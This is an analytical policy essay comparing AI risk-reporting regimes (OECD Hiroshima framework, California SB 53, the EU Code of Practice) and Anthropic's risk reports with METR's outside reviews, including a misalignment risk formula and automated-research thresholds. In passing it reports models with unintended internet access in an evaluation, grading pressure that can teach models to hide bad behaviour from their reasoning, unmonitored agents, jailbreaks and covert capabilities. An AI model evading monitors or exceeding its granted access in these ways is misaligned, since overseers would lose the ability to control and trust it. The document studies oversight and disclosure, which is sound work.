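The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* reports that organisations developing highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. Large technology firms paid more attention to risks to society and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish model cards, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts, which outsiders do not see. Several organisations found that filling in the reporting form helped their technical, legal and executive staff work out who was responsible for what.

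This adds little about safety thresholds. The largest developers had already published frameworks containing capability thresholds, and the analysis does not assess whether those thresholds are good, which it couldn't easily have done from these answers. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributes the wide variation between reports partly to the unstructured form, and notes that organisations often cited EU legislation as a guide to their own governance.

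Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Organisations described their red teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do.

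Bogen and colleagues also noticed that the companies under the most public scrutiny, which were best able to answer fully, sometimes gave less detail than others and relied on their own published documents. Those documents are often longer and better than anything the questionnaire would produce, but the sparse answers mean that the questionnaire works worst for the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe.

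Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. They have a point, since a company that admitted a weakness would score lower than one that kept quiet. But if nobody can compare the reports, a company with unusually good practices gets little credit for them.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the form on 28 May 2026, and by the Japanese ministry's count 57 organisations had pledged to use it. The form now distinguishes between companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them, and organisations that use those applications, and it marks which questions suit each group. Many of the open questions are now tick-box lists, followed by space for an explanation.

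The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now asks about thresholds explicitly. It lets an organisation tick a box to show that it has safety measures tied to "specific dangerous capability thresholds", and asks in Question 1A how the organisation defines "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". The wording is close to that of the Seoul commitments, which a footnote cites. The OECD lists Mistral AI, one of the Seoul signatories without a framework in METR's index, among the organisations that have pledged to fill in the new form. Question 1A may therefore lead to some disclosures that the Seoul commitments did not. However, an organisation without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead.

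The new version also has more precise questions about evaluations. The boxes under question 2 include outside red teaming, the involvement of a national AI safety institute, and "model elicitation or bottleneck assessments". Question 2.A covers who decides whether to deploy a model, what evidence they need and how far they can rely on the test results. Larch could answer that it requires extra safeguards once novices' success rate triples. Most questions also have a "metrics used" field, where the OECD wants the metrics' names, not their scores.

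Threat modelling appears only as a checkbox in the cybersecurity question. The examples beside it are attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). Larch's gang does neither, because it robs other people using a model that works as intended. An organisation could tick the box without considering how criminals might use its model, and readers could easily assume it had considered this.

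The tick-boxes will let the OECD count how many organisations have capability thresholds, starting with its next analysis, which will use reports received by 1 September 2026. But an organisation that adds safeguards when novices' success doubles will tick the same box as one that waits for a tenfold rise.

### California

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, several of which match steps in the Larch example. A developer must describe how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews those results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must also explain how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model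 gets around oversight.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

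A large developer could probably comply by writing a few sentences on each risk. The law doesn't require it to publish the number of runs, the human baseline or the sample questions that the STREAM standard asks for. Larch could leave out fraud, because the worst case it considered would cost $200 million, well below California's threshold for catastrophic damage.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

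Two kinds of information go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they have given the office. Frontier developers also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The summaries on internal use may be the most valuable documents the law requires, because a company's strongest model is often unreleased and outsiders may not know it exists.

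The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow one's own framework. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote treats the level of detail in the frameworks as one of the main choices California still faces in implementing the law. If the state accepts general descriptions, readers will learn little from SB 53 disclosures beyond what the voluntary frameworks already contain.

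The duty to comply applies to the document a company has designated as its framework. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not the older Preparedness Framework, so California may not be able to penalise OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The rule on misleading statements might still apply if OpenAI falsely claimed to have kept such a promise.

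### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Her office said the act would require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to assess large frontier developers and publish an annual report. This could matter more than the shorter deadline or the higher fines. California's confidential summaries go to an agency that mainly responds to disasters, whereas New York will have staff whose job is to understand these companies. They could notice, for example, that a developer had changed a threshold since the previous year.

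Illinois's law has similar rules and adds a third enforcer, but a developer that already publishes a framework for California may have little new to write.

### The European Union

Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act still requires companies that do not sign to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, reduce that risk, and show by other means that they comply. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

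That chapter requires documents similar to California's. The company must write a safety and security framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also send the office a report on each model it places on the EU market. It must publish summaries of both, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

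The model report must be much more detailed than California's transparency report. The company must explain how it ran each evaluation, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human scores. The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Finally, it must justify why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

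These details include much of what Reed and colleagues found missing from public model reports, but they are intended for the regulator. A company can leave them out of the public summary, which needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards.

The Code also comes closest to requiring a threat model. Signatories must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify and model how the harm could come about. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Because Anthropic is a signatory, it has to assess cyberattacks for the AI Office even though its own policy has no threshold for them.

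OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is the complete framework that California law requires. In Europe, it is only the public summary of a Safety and Security Framework that goes to the AI Office. European officials may therefore hold details of OpenAI's thresholds that neither the public nor California officials have seen.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Hungary has proposed also placing EU safety teams inside the companies. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation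 in California.

### The requirements compared

The laws in New York and Illinois follow California's model, so the table covers only California's.

| | Hiroshima, first version | Hiroshima, version 2.0 | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Eligible volunteers | Eligible volunteers, sorted by role | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
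| Thresholds | Not mentioned | A box to tick and a description | How the developer defines and assesses them | Measurable risk tiers, with reasons |
| Threat model | Could go under types of risk | A box to tick, for attacks on AI systems | Not mentioned | Risk scenarios and modelling |
| Evaluation results | Which ones the organisation publishes | Which ones it publishes, and the names of its metrics | Summaries at release | Methods, results and samples |
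| What becomes public | All answers | All answers | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary |
| What only officials see | Supporting material, if the OECD asks | Supporting material, if the OECD asks | Summaries on internal use, incident reports | Full framework and model reports |
| Consequence of a breach | Removal from the list | Removal from the list | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

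None of these laws and frameworks gives the public enough information to check a company's conclusion. The Hiroshima reports are fully public, but they don't have to include test results. The EU requires the most evidence but lets companies keep most of it from the public. California is in between, since it requires large developers to publish their results but accepts summaries.

### Weak thresholds and broken promises

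SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for setting a weak threshold in it. Suppose Larch had promised extra safeguards only if its model made novices ten times as successful. The model made them 3.6 times as successful, so Larch could have released it without extra safeguards and still complied with its framework. Suppose a more careful rival, Alder, promises safeguards if its model makes novices twice as successful, and an outside review within 30 days. If the review takes 40 days, Alder has broken its framework and could face a penalty, even though its customers were safer than Larch's throughout.

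By making companies' promises binding, California's law may have encouraged them to promise less. The legally safest framework contains few numbers, generous thresholds and phrases such as "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues had already found such phrases in most frameworks before the law took effect.

One defense of the rule is that legislators had no better standard to apply. To punish a company for a weak threshold, a court would have to know what a strong one was, and experts still disagree about how much harm most thresholds allow. Publication also puts some pressure on companies, because researchers, journalists and customers can compare one company's tenfold threshold with a rival's twofold one and ask for an explanation.

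That pressure works only if the thresholds are specific enough to compare. California could ensure this without setting the thresholds itself by treating a framework as incomplete unless it states which test results would put a model over each one. Larch could still choose tenfold, but it would have to say so. The EU already requires measurable tiers, which partly achieves this.

### Comparing answers written as prose

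In all these systems, thresholds described in free text are hard to compare. One developer might write that it acts on "significant" uplift, another that it acts when novices' success triples, and a third that it convenes a panel of experts. All three have described a threshold, but readers can't rank them by caution.

Bogen and colleagues recommend mixing structured and open questions, adding quantitative measures, giving examples of good answers, and setting some minimum expectations. They also want organisations to disclose whether anyone has independently audited their answers. Version 2.0 has the structured questions but does not ask for scores. Bogen and colleagues warn that asking for too much detail could put off small organisations, which is a good reason to keep the form short for a preparatory school but not for OpenAI or Google. The OECD already sorts respondents by role, so it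 could ask developers of frontier models for a few extra figures, such as the result that would trigger safeguards, the latest score and the number of runs.

Martino Lena proposes another remedy for choices that look technical but depend on values. The AI Office would maintain a standard public list of the points in a model's life at which a developer has to make such a choice. Companies would locate each of their decisions on the list and explain the principles behind it. They would still be free to decide as they liked, but they would no longer control which decisions were worth disclosing.

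One of Martino Lena's examples comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task but chose not to. This is cautious because it risks overstating the danger instead of missing it. OpenAI disclosed this scoring rule in the card but did not identify it as a judgment about which error is worse.

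A choice like this can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose Larch had left its model's refusals on during the first trial, and that of the 30 volunteers with the model, 12 had succeeded, 12 had failed, and six had made no progress because the model refused to help. Suppose also that five of the 30 volunteers with a search engine had succeeded, as before.

| How Larch counts the six refusals | Success rate with the model | Uplift |
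|---|---|---|
| As failures | 12 of 30 | 2.4 |
| Leaves them out | 12 of 24 | 3.0 |
| As successes | 18 of 30 | 3.6 |

Larch's threshold is a tripling, so the same trial puts the model below, exactly at or above the threshold depending on how the ratio is calculated. Readers could not see this from a report that gave only the final ratio.

In the other two examples, companies decided to go ahead with a release. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment. The company said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, but committed a few days later to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Martino Lena accepts that all these decisions may be defensible, but objects that outsiders have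 no standard place to look for them and no easy way to compare them with what other companies did.

The taxonomy would help most with comparing companies. If every signatory had to state how it counts refusals, the AI Office could see which company differed from the rest and ask why. The taxonomy would do less about weak thresholds, because a company could declare a lenient choice and keep it. Companies could also fill in the new fields as vaguely as they write now, unless the Office offered fixed options where there are few plausible choices, as with refusals.

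## Company risk reports and their outside review

California and the European Union largely let developers choose how to explain their reasoning, but Anthropic has set itself a stricter format. In a risk report, it must name each threat, present the evidence and safeguards, judge the remaining risk, and explain why it is going ahead. No other public document connects threat models, evaluations and thresholds as completely.

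The idea behind company risk reports predates the reports themselves. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a "very low" but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. They described the report as practice for possible future obligations, and published it with an internal review and an outside review by METR. Anthropic's policy has required risk reports since February 2026.

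### What a risk report has to contain

Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover every publicly available model. The reports must cover an unreleased model only if it poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale research without human involvement meets this condition. The reports could omit an unreleased model that had improved only at biology, even though an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal it.

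The rule on unreleased models has already led Anthropic to disclose one. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August report revealed Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic's staff use heavily. The company has no plans to release it, so the public would not have learned about it from a system card.

For each threat, Anthropic first explains why it chose the threat, how the harm could come about, what it found when it tested each model, and which safeguards were in place and how well they worked. It then judges the absolute risk that remains. It also has to discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the company meets the standard it recommends to the whole industry. In this format, Larch would have to put its estimate of a 2 percent chance of fraud next to the trial in which six of 30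 volunteers succeeded, so readers could see how far the estimate went beyond the trial results.

After covering each threat separately, the reports give an overall rating, plans for further monitoring, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's February and August reports both present the benefits as those of its "operating as a frontier AI company". That suggests a judgment about the company as a whole, which would be hard to use to decide whether a particular model, such as Model 2, was worth the risk it added.

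Anthropic must also report noteworthy departures from the practices described in its previous report, even temporary ones, along with goals it missed and any decisions to start using a riskier model internally between reports. Mowshowitz lists several disclosures from this part of the August report. Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour, and let some agents with access to sensitive resources run without restrictions or monitoring. Grading pressure can teach a model to leave signs of bad behaviour out of its reasoning, which weakens any argument in the report that relies on that reasoning. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to admit to all of them. The best argument for the format is that outsiders could hardly have found any of this themselves.

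### The weapons chapter in August 2026

Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages and covers the period up to 15 July. It discusses known and novel chemical and biological weapons in one chapter, while the February report gave them a chapter each. The February chapter on novel weapons covered the threat model, the models concerned, how people used them, what they could do, safeguards, the overall assessment, the outlook, and a comparison with the industry-wide recommendations. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risks from both kinds of weapon low, with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons.

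The two ratings depend on different things. For known weapons, a model reaches the threshold if it significantly helps someone with a basic technical background. Anthropic has applied the matching protections since May 2025, so it can no longer rely mainly on its models being too weak to help. This rating depends on whether the filters stop dangerous requests, whether the right people have exemptions, and how quickly the company finds and fixes jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's restrictions. In February Anthropic separately discussed "universal" jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on many different requests.

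This rating got worse because of a gap in Anthropic's safeguards, not because of what the models could do. Anthropic discovered that its filters had not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company then revised its earlier rating retroactively. The February rating had assumed that the safeguards were working everywhere, an error that a better capability test would not have exposed.

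For novel weapons, the main question is still whether the model is capable enough. The threshold is a model that can replace a specialist of a kind that numbers perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. A developer can test parts of that specialist's work but cannot safely run the whole project as a test. "Substantial uncertainty" is therefore an honest description, but it gives readers little idea of what result would have changed the rating.

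Anthropic had also reworded this threshold since February. Mowshowitz thinks AI substituting for scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the company now considers only that route. The report lists the change near the beginning, which is good practice, but anyone comparing the February and August ratings for novel weapons still has to remember that they are based on different definitions.

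Neither rating indicates how much risk would have been too much. Larch could compare an expected loss of $4 million with its limit of $10 million. Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds but no such limit on harm, so there is no stated maximum to compare a "low" rating with.

The report's length and terminology also make it hard to understand. SiliconANGLE wrote that the misalignment category "encompasses smaller hazards", but Anthropic's definition concerns sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely. The Next Web complained that most coverage led with the misalignment rating instead of the more serious news in the weapons chapter. If reporters who cover AI misread or overlook parts of the report, most other readers will need someone to interpret it.

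### How the misalignment argument fits together

Anthropic's most elaborate argument is the one about misalignment. It defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent, and divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Some could be unknown and "pervasive", appearing across a wide range of situations. The rest could be unknown and "context-dependent", appearing only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the company considers how likely it is (p), how much harm it would do (h), and what fraction of that harm would get past the safeguards (u):

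Risk = Σ p × h × u

The eight claims in the chapter supply these terms in words. The last column gives Mowshowitz's opinion of each.

| Claim | Anthropic's judgment | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Probably right for now |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Reasonable, if only catastrophes count |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely | Agrees, with doubts about the evidence |
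| 4. Expected harm from unknown, context-dependent misalignment | Low, with less confidence | Probably right, but weakly argued |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Doubts several supporting arguments |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Disagrees |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Yes | Disagrees |
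| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low | Enough by itself to rule out "very low" overall |

He objects to the sixth claim, arguing that safeguards are unlikely to catch pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice trouble in general, citing a cyber evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

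The formula is true by definition, as he also points out, and the difficulty lies in the terms, which depend on each other. In an invented example, known misalignment contributes 0.01 units of expected harm. Pervasive misalignment has a 1 percent chance of existing, would do 100 units of harm, and would get past the safeguards half the time, which adds 0.5. Context-dependent misalignment has a 5 percent chance of existing, would do 20 units of harm, and would get past them a fifth of the time, which adds 0.2 and brings the total to 0.71.

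Suppose the first claim is wrong and the models are good at hiding what they do. Tests would have missed more, so the two chances might really be 5 and 10 percent, and 90 percent of the harm might get through in both cases. This one mistaken assumption changes four of the terms and raises the total to 0.01 + 4.5 + 1.8, or 6.31, almost nine times as much. Anthropic acknowledges this dependence, and the first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

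According to Mowshowitz, the claims taken at face value would have supported a "very low" rating. Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. The chapter also has a review by Claude, the company's own model, which includes a concern about how far training may have undermined the alignment tests. People can check whether the faults listed in the review are real, but a model's opinion of the case for its own safety is not independent evidence.

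### Other ways of reporting the same risks

In its September guidelines, OpenAI wants the safety argument made earlier, with structured documentation in place before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge with each generation of models, which makes it hard to write arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

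Anthropic's August report assessed models that its staff were already using. A document required before training continues could stop a dangerous model from being created, but it would have to rely more on forecasts because nobody could test the finished model yet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, is organised by the stages of a model's life. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from other systems. During internal use, it tests alignment and watches behaviour closely. After release, it protects against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage, and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure is more precise than most safety commitments, and an outside auditor could test it. Anthropic's arrangement by threat makes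 it easier to find a single verdict on biological weapons.

The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators covers internal use more narrowly. OpenAI applies that framework's risk assessment to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around oversight.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues focus on the period before release. They note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They offer one format for internal-use reports that would satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. A developer would write a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue there that this use was safe. It could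 generally report only on its most capable or most dangerous internal model.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose sending the insider-threat indicators mainly to regulators, in confidence. A company's staff are among the people who might misuse an internal model, and a public list of weak points would help them. This seems sensible, but the public would then depend on officials having the time and skill to read what they receive.

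An outside body can also write the report itself. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of how AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control. Because one assessor studied all four companies, they are easier to compare than they would be from four reports by different authors. The study covered only one kind of risk during one month, and all four companies had agreed to take part.

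### Who chooses the reviewer, and on what terms

Anthropic selects its outside reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability evaluations, including the ways these can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not have a family or romantic relationship with anyone there. The company also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work for AI developers like itself.

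In a full review under the policy, the reviewer receives the report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs for legal reasons. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly on whether the report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how the company could reduce the risks. The reviewer also judges the redactions in the public version, including whether any of them matter to a disagreement. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

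Those are good terms, but Anthropic rarely has to offer them. A full review is required only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully judging the report's conclusions. The Trust can request a review at any other time. According to Mowshowitz, who thinks the Trust should request one next time, it had not done so for the August report.

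The company's own finding determines whether the policy requires an outside review. This is a weakness because a review is most useful when a developer has wrongly concluded that its model is below the threshold, and the policy does not guarantee one in that case. Developers and reviewers can disagree on such questions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

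Anthropic may also divide a report among outside specialists, so that none of them has to see all of it. A biosecurity expert can judge the weapons chapter better than METR can, and METR's two reviews of the August report covered only misalignment and automated research. But the overall risk rating depends on every chapter, and this arrangement might leave no outside reader able to assess it.

METR has worked for Anthropic under varying terms. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version that Anthropic had sent. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received five passages missing from the public version for that earlier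 work, along with a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Later that year, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could edit the resulting summary.

| Work | What the reviewer sees | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
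| Review of the misalignment chapter, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report only | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of automated research, November 2026 | Scores for unreleased models, training metrics and interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information |
| Full review under the policy | The report with only legal redactions, and some answers to questions | Could enforce confidentiality only |

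All four count as outside review, but they give readers different reasons for trust. A reviewer who knows that the company can veto publication may soften a criticism without being asked. Nobody can tell from the finished text whether this happened, so it helps that METR states the terms at the top of each document.

### METR's review of the misalignment chapter

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company commented. The reviewers began the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators,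 and they expected different terms in future.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its internal monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

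METR confirmed the rating, but the argument it found most convincing was that models are not yet able to carry out serious sabotage. If they become able to, that argument will no longer hold, and Anthropic will have to rely on the arguments that METR found inadequate. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer may rely heavily on capability limits at first but is expected to make a fuller case later, with restrictions on what AI systems can access inside the company and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive.

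METR had reached a similar split verdict in May. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but found the evidence in the February report inadequate to establish it (METR, 2026). A company can reach the right conclusion about its risk through a weak argument, and readers who see only the rating cannot tell whether the argument was sound. The comments on reasoning are therefore probably the most valuable part of a review.

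In Anthropic's defence, nobody has a reliable way to prove that a model lacks hidden aims, so any developer may be unable to meet the standard that METR applied. "Far from adequate for confidently ruling out" is therefore a weaker criticism here than it would be of a bridge or an aircraft. But the evidence is still inadequate, and the difficulty of obtaining better evidence supports METR's reading that the low rating reflects what the models cannot yet do.

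### What readers lose to redaction

Anthropic's policy allows redactions to meet legal obligations, protect intellectual property, keep the public safe and preserve personal privacy. The company must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason for each one. At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, and any of them can object if the public version is misleading.

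Readers usually lose little when a company withholds details for safety. They can judge whether a weapons test was demanding without seeing the questions, and a reviewer can confirm that the questions were hard. The examples behind METR's doubts about monitoring are an exception. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to keep such weaknesses quiet, but leaving them out made its position look better than METR thought it was. Anthropic could reduce this problem by stating whether the withheld material strengthens or weakens its case. An attacker would learn almost nothing from that, and readers would know whether to be more or less confident in the company's case.

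Redactions for competitive reasons did more to limit what evaluators could publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

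Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR controlled the conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. He reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa also notes that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of its chapter on automated research than in the public one.

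McCandlish's argument has some force on safety grounds, because everyone would have less time to prepare if the details helped careless rivals speed up. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest decided a particular case. To check a company's claims about the threshold for automated research, readers need evidence of how fast it is improving its models. The company can hardly hide that evidence from competitors without also hiding it from the public.

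A trusted reviewer is the best available substitute, and METR currently does much of this work for Anthropic. That gives one nonprofit a lot of influence over what the public believes about one of the most capable developers. If a second organisation with the same access made its own assessment independently, readers could see whether it reached the same judgments as METR. Regulators could add the power to demand documents, which the EU's AI Office has and neither reviewer would. Brinsa notes that Anthropic was free to refuse METR's individual requests even during its most open assessment so far.

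## A threshold reached: automated AI research at Anthropic

In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its safety threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is the point at which AI does enough of the work of improving AI to speed up progress dramatically, which would leave less time to prepare for every other danger. Anthropic had worded the threshold four different ways since March 2025, and METR had twice reviewed the company's evidence. Outsiders can therefore follow most of the case from published documents, though the main gap is the forecast behind the final decision.

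### From two levels to one

| Version | In effect from | What counts as crossing | Pace of progress compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Automating an entry-level researcher's job (lower level), or two years of growth in one (upper level) | The average for 2018 to early 2024 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of progress into one | 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Models that could replace all research staff, or a doubled pace plausibly due to automation | The pace expected without significant help from AI |
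| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | The same two routes, with further acceleration likely | That pace, and also the fastest extended progress before AI helped much |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) defined the upper level by the growth of effective training compute, a measure that counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic roughly estimated that each year, computing power for the leading models had grown 4.2-fold, better algorithms had contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training another factor of 3. Multiplying the three gives about 35-fold growth a year. Two years of such growth in one year would be 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

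That version also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it. By February 2026, this had become hard to show even for the lower threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling out that ability called for assessments "more subjective than we would like".

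Crossing the lower level would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. It published such an explanation for Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was sensible, since the test's result depended on opinion.

Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the lower level in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and kept a single threshold. A model would now count as crossing it only if the company determined that it had, and no longer if the company was merely in doubt. Anthropic noted that adding earlier thresholds that were easier to measure might be sensible. The July version repeats this note but still has no such threshold.

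### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

Readers noticed that the February wording could refer to AI doubling either the rate at which models improve or how much each researcher gets done. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the rate at which models improve. It added that Anthropic would also meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

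Anthropic's own example shows how demanding a doubled pace is. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, that takes an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

Suppose researchers become twice as productive while computing power still grows threefold. At best, they find two years' worth of algorithmic improvements in one year, a ninefold gain. The total is 3 × 9, or 27-fold, which is only a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold, or two years of normal progress, they would have to improve algorithms 27-fold, which is three years' worth of algorithmic improvements in one year.

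In practice the gap is wider, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In that model, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. If everyone at Anthropic became three times as productive, the company would advance at only about 1.4 times its old pace.

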